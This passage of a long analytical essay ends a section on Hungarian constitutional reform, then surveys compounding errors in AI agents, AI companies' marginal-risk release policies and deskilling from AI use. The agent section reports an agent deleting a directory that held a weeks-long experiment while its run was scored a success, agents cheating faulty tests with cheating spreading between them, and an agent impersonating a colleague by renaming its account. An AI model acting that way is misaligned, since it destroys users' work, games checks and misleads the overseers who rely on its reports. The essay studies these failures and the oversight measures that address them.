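So Hungary meets the criterion, but more narrowly than the landslide suggests. The correction took sixteen years and needed two-thirds of the seats. If Fidesz had lost narrowly or refused to concede, Hungary could easily have failed. The correction also came far too late for the judges who lost their posts in 2012, with the strange exception of Baka.

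Someone judging the laws in 2011 would have learned more by asking what a future opponent would need to reverse each one than by asking whether it was reversible, because on paper all of them were. Changing a cardinal law required two-thirds of parliament. Replacing a constitutional judge with a new twelve-year term could mean waiting up to twelve years, or three elections. These requirements were known on the day parliament voted, before anyone had misused the laws, and they increased with almost every law.

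The 17th amendment has brought some of them down by letting a simple majority change more laws. Any party that wins two-thirds of the seats can still change the constitution itself, and Fidesz and Tisza each won that many with 53% of the vote. Magyar has announced a public debate about a new constitution, but unless the two-thirds threshold changes, the next party to reach it will be able to replace the new constitution alone, as Fidesz did with the previous one in 2011.

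## Small errors in long chains of work by AI agents

An AI agent can make a hundred decisions in twenty minutes, each of which may build on the last, whereas Hungary's parliament took years to pass the laws that weakened its courts. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) uses the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Most AI agents today are language models connected to a program that lets them run commands, open web pages and edit files. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next one, and a person may not review the work until the end.

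### The chain formula

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability pⁿ. If p is 99% and the task has 100 steps, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, the agent could make only about one error in every 950 steps.

The formula assumes that every error is fatal and that nobody corrects any. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), a study of how agents divide up their work, uses a similar formula for errors in an agent's notes and concedes that it is too harsh, since one wrong fact is usually survivable. Correction also raises the chance of success over 100 steps, from 37% to 61% if the agent repairs half its errors in time, and to 90% if it repairs nine in ten.

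### The half-life of an agent

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured a task by how long a person would need for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of such work. If L is the length of task that it completes half the time, then

success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/L)

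The agent's chance of completing a task halves with each additional length L, its half-life. It is 80% reliable only on tasks up to 0.322L long (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5), and 99% reliable only up to about 0.0145L. If it completes half of all ten-hour tasks, these limits are 3.2 hours and about nine minutes.

Ord compared the half-life model with measurements by METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The best agent of early 2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks that took people 59 minutes, and an 80% rate on tasks that took them 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% rate at 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. The model didn't fit people's results. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, from which the model predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed over 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting their earlier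 mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with an extra number, k:

success = 0.5^((t/L)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a half-life of ten hours, the two versions give:

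| Length of task for a person | Success if the rate is constant | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% |

With k = 0.6, the agent is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about half a minute. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a limit about twenty times longer. An operator who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a usable figure from either curve.

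### Does the failure rate really fall?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish that agents catch more of their errors as they go, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest. Its average success rate falls by 29% as task length increases from zero to one hour, but by only 9% from eight to nine hours, because at eight hours it already fails nearly all the harder tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant for each kind of task.

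Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. A small open model worked through a chain of sums, each using the previous answer. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model did 32 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions seemed to cause the largest part of the drop.

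These were small models doing an artificial task. Still, anyone who uses an error rate measured on short tasks in the chain formula for long ones may get an overly optimistic estimate.

### Errors that stop the work and errors that stay in it

Direct observation shows that agents correct many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 55% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 33% of 201 errors on the web. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered about 21 percentage points more often than the older Claude 3.7.

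*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test by measuring whether the agent still completed the task after its first mistake. In 2,518 runs from programming, computer use and science, the agent did so only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs it never noticed the mistake. One wrong step made the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, so the errors were far from independent.

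Whether an agent recovered from an error depended largely on feedback. Programming agents often missed their own mistakes, but a failed test or an error message exposed them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, nearly every agent eventually recovered from explicit setbacks such as hunger or a rejected building site. But the same agents dropped details of long plans when nothing signalled a problem.

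Greater ability helps little with silent errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared models whose success on office-style computer tasks ranged from 5% to 85%. When they took over their own failed runs without a hint, even the best noticed that something was wrong at most 37.7% of the time, and none recovered from a planning error. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), also reports that models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

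An error that stops the work delays it, but somebody finds out, whereas a silent error stays in the product with no obvious point at which anyone will notice it. One agent in Rahman's data ran out of disk space while building a software project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

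Dividing work among agents can make errors harder to see. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. When a website refused access, an agent working alone answered 73% of the affected questions correctly. Accuracy was 54% when a lead agent had to delegate the searching and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. The lead agent saw only its helper's final report, so it might not know that a source was missing.

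### Twenty edits to a document

Silent errors are hard to measure because someone has to know what the correct document would look like. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoided this problem by using edits that a model could reverse. For example, a model split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merged them again. A perfect model would return the original. The study tested 19 models on chains of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, using real documents from 52 fields.

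The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip of two edits and 71.5% after 20 edits. If every round trip had lost the same share of content as the first, only 56% would have survived 20 edits, so simple compounding overstates the loss here. Later rounds often repeated earlier edits, which may have reduced the loss. But the loss didn't level off, and after 100 edits GPT 5.4 had less than 60% left.

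About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10% of the document, while many others were nearly perfect. A check that caught every large loss would therefore prevent most of the damage. But a user is more likely to notice a missing page than a changed figure, and the strongest models tended to corrupt content, while weaker ones mostly deleted it.

Short tests were a poor guide to long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 kept about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT 5 kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 kept 64%. Basic tools for reading files and running code made all four models tested with them slightly worse. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and progress had been fast. GPT 4o, which came out 16 months before GPT 5.4, kept only 15%.

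Programming was the exception, since 17 of the 19 models could edit Python files almost without loss. But code can pass its tests and still become harder to change. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write 36 programs and then extend their own code, over 196 stages in total. One of the programs was a search tool that at first had to handle only Python files and eventually had to handle five more languages. No agent completed any program without failing a test, and the best agent passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages.

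In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the code's complexity ended up in functions that were already too complicated. This share grew five times faster per stage than in code from human projects. Instructions to write clean code gave the agents a better start, but the code then deteriorated just as fast, and each stage cost about 12% more. In the stock-and-repair model, the instructions reduced the initial damage but not the yearly inflow.

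### When agents make the same mistake

Copies of one model have the same training and the same weaknesses, so their errors tend to add up instead of cancelling. Zhao cites a finding from METR's repeated runs that suggests how strong this effect can be. All attempts at a task by the same agent had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The results may also match because some tasks are harder than their length suggests, but in either case a second attempt by the same agent is a weak check.

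Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade code written to fit the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected, for example, counted as cheating.

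When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though a reviewer caught nearly all of it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, although it was a copy of the model that wrote them. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where later agents could see how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there cheated too.

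An early warning worked much better than a late one. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds without warnings, but only to 12% with them.

The 94% comes from an experiment with a single OpenAI model, which made up about four-fifths of all the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. No task could be completed honestly, so the agents had more reason to cheat than they would in most work. On a second problem in the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the model and the task, but an operator who tests agents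 one at a time would miss it.

### Limiting the number of unsupervised steps

Osogami proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without supervision. In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions once experience has shown that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. This caps the latency in Christiano's formula, provided the person checking the work can recognise an error.

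Suppose an agent does a task of 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time, and a person checks the work every ten steps and sends faulty stretches back to be redone. On average, the agent then needs about 111 steps and the person makes about 11 checks. If the person checks only at the end and the agent starts over after each failure, the agent needs about 273 steps. If the person checks every ten steps but misses half of the faulty stretches, only about 60% of the finished tasks are free of errors.

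Osogami argues for the limit but does not test it experimentally. The weakest part of the argument is the inference from T − 1 to T, because many small extensions can add up to a large one, and in Zhao's experiment a longer task made even the early steps less reliable. Osogami also assumes that developers can rule out harmful single actions, but the agent that deleted the experiment did so with a single action.

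A count of steps may also be the wrong measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the agent, and those two did the damage. A limit on outside changes would have been more useful than a limit on steps.

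At that pace, an agent takes about 130 actions in half an hour. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered a monitoring delay of that length when they modelled a typical AI company from public documents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They also found that code review judged each change separately, and that nobody outside the company could tell who was responsible for the changes' cumulative effect on security.

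Checks take people's time, and they can block good work. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes incidents in which automatic controls wrongly stopped correct work by agents. In the four cases measured in agent turns, agents lost between 107 and 943 turns to each mistake. Checks are also less useful if people no longer have the skill to judge the work.

### Going back to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that an operator can restore after an error. It limits how much work one error can spoil, as long as the error affects only what the checkpoint saves.

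Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and estimated that restoring the agents' own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or a policy, so the restored agents would probably have repeated it. An AI model classified the runs, which makes the exact numbers less certain.

Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible near the end, so an operator who kept only the latest checkpoint would usually have saved the error too. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, often much earlier, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

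Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo changes outside the system being restored. The renamed account would have kept its new name. Worse, a restored agent may have no record of a payment it has already made, and may make it again.

The operator has to find the first mistake to choose the right checkpoint. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on this, and the best located the mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. A small model the researchers trained for the purpose did better. They used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task, which raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of programming tasks. The operator has to pay for all the attempts and run each on a separate copy of the data so that a bad one does no lasting damage.

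### A guarantee for whole runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, offer a statistical guarantee that doesn't need independent steps. Their method gives each step a risk score, combines the scores and accepts a run only if the result is below a threshold. The system retries the other runs or passes them to a person. To set the threshold, an operator audits n past runs and chooses the loosest one for which

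(1 + number of bad runs accepted) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 audited runs and α = 5%, the threshold may accept at most four bad runs, which keeps the probability that the next run is both bad and accepted at 5% or less. The audit has to cover the whole run, because checking only the final answer can miss a wrong document or a faulty tool result earlier. In the researchers' tests, mostly on simulated or simple question-answering tasks, the method kept the risk below its target.

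The 5% is a share of all runs, including those sent to a person. If the system accepts only a tenth of runs, half of those could be bad and the guarantee would still hold. An operator could meet the guarantee by sending every run to a person, so the main burden is the number of interventions.

New runs must also resemble the audited ones. An updated model, a changed website, or a cheat that spreads through a shared record can break that assumption. Opoku and Banahene have a version that allows for gradual change, but it needs an estimate of how much the change affects the risk.

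Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee limits the risk of each run, not the total. A company that starts a million runs a year at α = 5% may accept 50,000 bad ones. To keep the expected number to 100, it would need an α of 0.01%. It would then have to audit at least 9,999 past runs, and its threshold could not let through any bad ones among them.

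## AI releases judged by the risk each one adds

AI companies also face the problem of totals when they release new models. Many judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk the model adds compared with some baseline. If a person with basic scientific training has a 2% chance of making a dangerous pathogen without the model and a 6% chance with it, the marginal risk is four percentage points.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think it is generally sensible to judge a release by the risk it adds, partly because this marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has the statistics to estimate how likely a model is to cause one. But researchers can give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Transport regulators in Europe similarly require a new system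 to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

### The choice of baseline

The result depends heavily on what the company compares its model with. The table uses invented figures for the same person and the same new model.

| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The technology of 2023 | 2% | 4 points |
| Today's search engines, published research and downloadable models | 4% | 2 points |
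| The company's own last model | 5% | 1 point |
| The best competing model | 5.8% | 0.2 points |

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, define a "pre-AI" baseline as the technology of 2023 and a "post-AI" baseline as one that includes the riskiest models already available. They reviewed companies' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

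Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would add far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people to begin with.

### Twenty releases at 5% each

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the current level of risk by no more than 5%. If twenty models in a row each add the full 5%, they all pass, but the increases compound and the risk grows by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65.

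| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 5% | 108% |
| 20th | 5% | 165% |

Five companies that each released four models a year would together make all the releases in the table within a year. If the rule instead compared every model with the starting level of risk and allowed a rise of at most 50%, it would block the ninth release.

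The rule permits this much growth, but actual risk may grow more slowly. If each release added 5% of the starting level rather than the current level, the risk would only double. It could fall if companies withdrew old models or improved their safeguards. But an evaluation that is typically wrong by 10% can't detect a 5% increase, so some releases that pass may add more risk than the rule allows.

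Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument. The problem resembles the cod scientists' shifting baseline, except that here the companies being judged help to move the baseline.

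### What the companies' rules allow

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks available in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had a section on marginal risk since April 2025. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets the conditions for doing so. The company must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that this framework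 remained the foundation of its approach.

The last condition does restrain companies, but only loosely. If several companies each stayed slightly safer than the least careful one, all of them could end up close to its level of safety.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. By May 2025 its policy also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk "would be small". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its safety recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

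If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the risk its own model adds, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. It must also report what it did to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to delay highly capable models when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

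Google DeepMind wrote in the September 2025 version of its framework that it might adjust its security for a model whose capabilities were not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security. Microsoft's 2025 framework compares new models with "currently available" tools, including models anyone can download, so each downloadable release can raise the baseline for the next.

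Meta's 2025 framework set a particularly demanding test. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each had a model that could guide a terrorist through the same attack, neither model would reach the threshold on a literal reading, because the terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

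### Revisions that few readers would notice

A company can also change the framework itself. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether a reader of only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it.

In 64% of cases, the account did not describe what had changed and in which direction. In 30%, it did not even mention the general type of commitment. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of these unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In nine cases, a company replaced a file with altered text without giving it a new version number.

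The exact percentages deserve some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 results, and no second person coded them independently. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. A company may also have a good reason to drop a rule, for example if a test no longer works. Anthropic now publishes a marked-up copy of each revision that shows every change, but readers still have to work out which changes matter.

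Even so, someone who sees that a 2026 model "met the framework" can't assume it would have met the 2025 version. To judge whether risk is slowly growing, they would have to apply the old rules to the new model.

### The case for considering competitors

If attackers can already download a model that does everything they want, a company that withholds an equivalent one protects almost nobody and deprives its customers of the benefits. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the world could even become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

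A fixed baseline can also block a release that reduces harm. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, or 10,000 times a day. A competitor releases one that does so once in 50,000. If half the conversations move to the new chatbot, dangerous answers fall to 6,000 a day (5,000 from the old one and 1,000 from the new). The release prevents 4,000 dangerous answers a day, but it would be judged to add 1,000 if the baseline were a world without chatbots.

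This is a good argument for some releases, and a regulator who ignored it could leave people using the worse product. It works here because the new chatbot replaces a more dangerous one, but it doesn't justify a company weakening its own safeguards to match a competitor's.

### Right for one company, wrong for all

Each company may be right that a harm would happen without it, but that is no defence of the industry as a whole. Each row of the table has three developers.

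| Situation | Total risk | Reduction if one holds back | Reduction if all hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can use any of the three models and have a 10% chance of success | 10% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster | 3.0% | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Each developer independently has an 80% chance of causing a disaster | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 99.2 points |

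In the second row, the defence fails even for a company acting alone, because holding back would remove about a third of the risk. In the other two rows, each of the three companies can truthfully say that holding back alone would prevent little, even though together they cause all of the risk.

Readers of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about this arithmetic. One objected that only three to ten developers build the most advanced models, so each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The reply gave an example in which a third developer adds just 2.88 points to a risk of 86.4%. If the risks are independent, one developer's contribution is that small only when disaster is already very likely, so its small size is a poor reason to proceed.

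The first row depends on attackers being able to switch freely between models. Williams and colleagues doubt that they can do this in practice. Attackers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may find it difficult to run. They may also gain by combining models with different strengths. The defence is weaker still for accidents, because a chatbot that harms some of its users will harm more people if more people use it.

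A company also needs to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, but competitors keep some of this secret. Companies struggle to answer these questions even about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required them.

The problem gets worse when companies count the systems they expect from competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If two companies each release a model early because they expect the other to, both forecasts come true, and neither company has to admit its part in making that happen.

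Courts have dealt with similar excuses. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

### Who could keep count of the total

An absolute threshold limits a model's risk regardless of what competitors do, so the baseline doesn't move. At present, companies mostly set and apply their own thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. California can fine a large developer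 up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is hard to show that a developer has violated a vague commitment.

A clear threshold for each model would still limit risk only one decision at a time. If twenty models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. Someone would have to combine the risks, and nobody can yet measure a 1% chance of an unprecedented event.

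Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common unit for the misuse of AI, which is the extra harm expected each year. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

and subtract the harm expected without AI. Suppose there are 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the yearly harm is $100 million. If a model increases the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the harm rises to $300 million, of which AI adds $200 million. The researchers then adjust for how the company releases the model. If restricting it to trusted customers cut the added harm to a tenth, that release would add $20 million.

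Risk estimates in the same unit are easier to compare and add than levels called "high" and "critical". But adding up every company's estimate could count the same attack several times, since one criminal might use any of five models.

The data are also poor. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI model that raised that cost by 1% would cause $5 billion of harm a year, too little to detect when the total is so uncertain. The other numbers in their cyber model are largely illustrative guesses, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to propose a limit. Outsiders could use the method to compare companies now, but enforcement would need an oversight body with the power to audit the companies.

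Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, go further and propose a risk budget. They divide the risk people will accept from an AI system among its data, hardware and model, and continually estimate how much of the budget each is using. If the estimate gets too high, the operator changes the part responsible.

This budget covers one deployed system, so it would not detect the combined risk from twenty systems that each stayed within their own limits. The earlier study of web advertising found the same weakness in separate privacy budgets for each advertiser. Banerjee and Raju also can't observe the risk directly and have to infer it from how the system behaves, and somebody first has to decide how bad each kind of harm is and how much is acceptable.

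An industry-wide risk budget would need a public authority to manage it and an estimate of how much risk each release adds. If the authority accepted a 1% yearly risk of some catastrophe and expected twenty releases, each could add about 0.05%. No current test can distinguish a model that adds 0.05% from one that adds 0.5%. Under the ozone treaty, officials could count tonnes of CFCs at the factory, but AI risk has no comparable unit to measure.

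An authority could at least count the releases and limit their number. If each release raises the risk by 5%, ten releases multiply it by 1.63 and twenty multiply it by 2.65. The limit would fail if companies made each release twice as large a step, and it would miss models that companies use only internally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is drafting a policy on the speed of development, to go alongside rules on releasing dangerous models.

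On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed principles for AI legislation that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The pause will provide some evidence on whether one company's restraint achieves anything. If competitors keep releasing models at the same speed and Anthropic's customers move to less careful companies, the pause may prevent little harm. If competitors slow down too, the claim that the harm would have happened anyway will look much weaker.

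## Human skill, knowledge and influence under growing use of AI

A limit on dangerous releases would not prevent harm from ordinary, helpful use of AI. People who hand a task to AI may slowly lose the skill to do it, or never learn it, and they may need that skill to notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers have measured some such losses in individuals over minutes to months, but the argument that AI could permanently deprive humanity of control over its institutions is a forecast about decades.

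### Doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they used AI on some patients but not others, and found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

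If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one extra patient in every 17. But nobody had randomly assigned patients to the earlier and later periods. The later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. Zhou worries more about differences that nobody measured, and notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall in detection was larger at centres with higher starting rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three.

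A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% afterwards. Among the experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

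These results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

Both studies could also be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is removed. In that case the recovery rate would be high, and the doctors would have lost a habit of looking carefully more than a skill.

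A hospital also has to weigh the loss against what AI adds. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If a hospital gained those eight points when it used AI and lost six when it didn't, it would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI on more than about 43% of them (6 ÷ 14). But Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that doctors in the earlier trials did worse without AI because they were using it on other patients. If so, part of the eight-point gain is the same loss counted twice.

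Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, rates the evidence of lost skill as a "signal", a level below a demonstrated effect. That rating seems right, although the review counts only the Polish study.

### Learning with AI, then working without it

Most of the randomised trials involve people learning something, not experts who might forget it. In the best known, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who could use it freely did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, which largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

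Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who had used AI did worse on their own after a session of 10 to 15 minutes. They asked adults online to solve fraction problems, gave half of them a chatbot that already had the answers, and removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with the chatbot could meet that requirement by copying its answers. When a second experiment screened everyone before the chatbot appeared, the gap was six points instead of 17.

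In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI scored 13 points lower than those who had not, and skipped more questions. Nobody was paid more for correct answers, so some may have seen little reason to try once the AI was taken away. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to catch an agent's silent errors. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

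The best evidence on the other side comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI did better on a test straight afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later, when they also wrote better essays unaided.

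| Trial | People | Unaided score without earlier AI | Unaided score after AI | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (second experiment) | 585 | 77% | 71% | At once |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | At once |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 | 67% | 50% | At once |
| Contractor and Reyes, technical topic | 211 | 56.3% | 63.5% | At once |
| Contractor and Reyes, same topic | 211 | 50.0% | 53.9% | A week later |

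Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no evidence of harm when participants answered follow-up questions without AI, and a modest benefit for those with less education. But the questions were about the task participants had just done, so the result is only weak evidence about whether they could do a new one.

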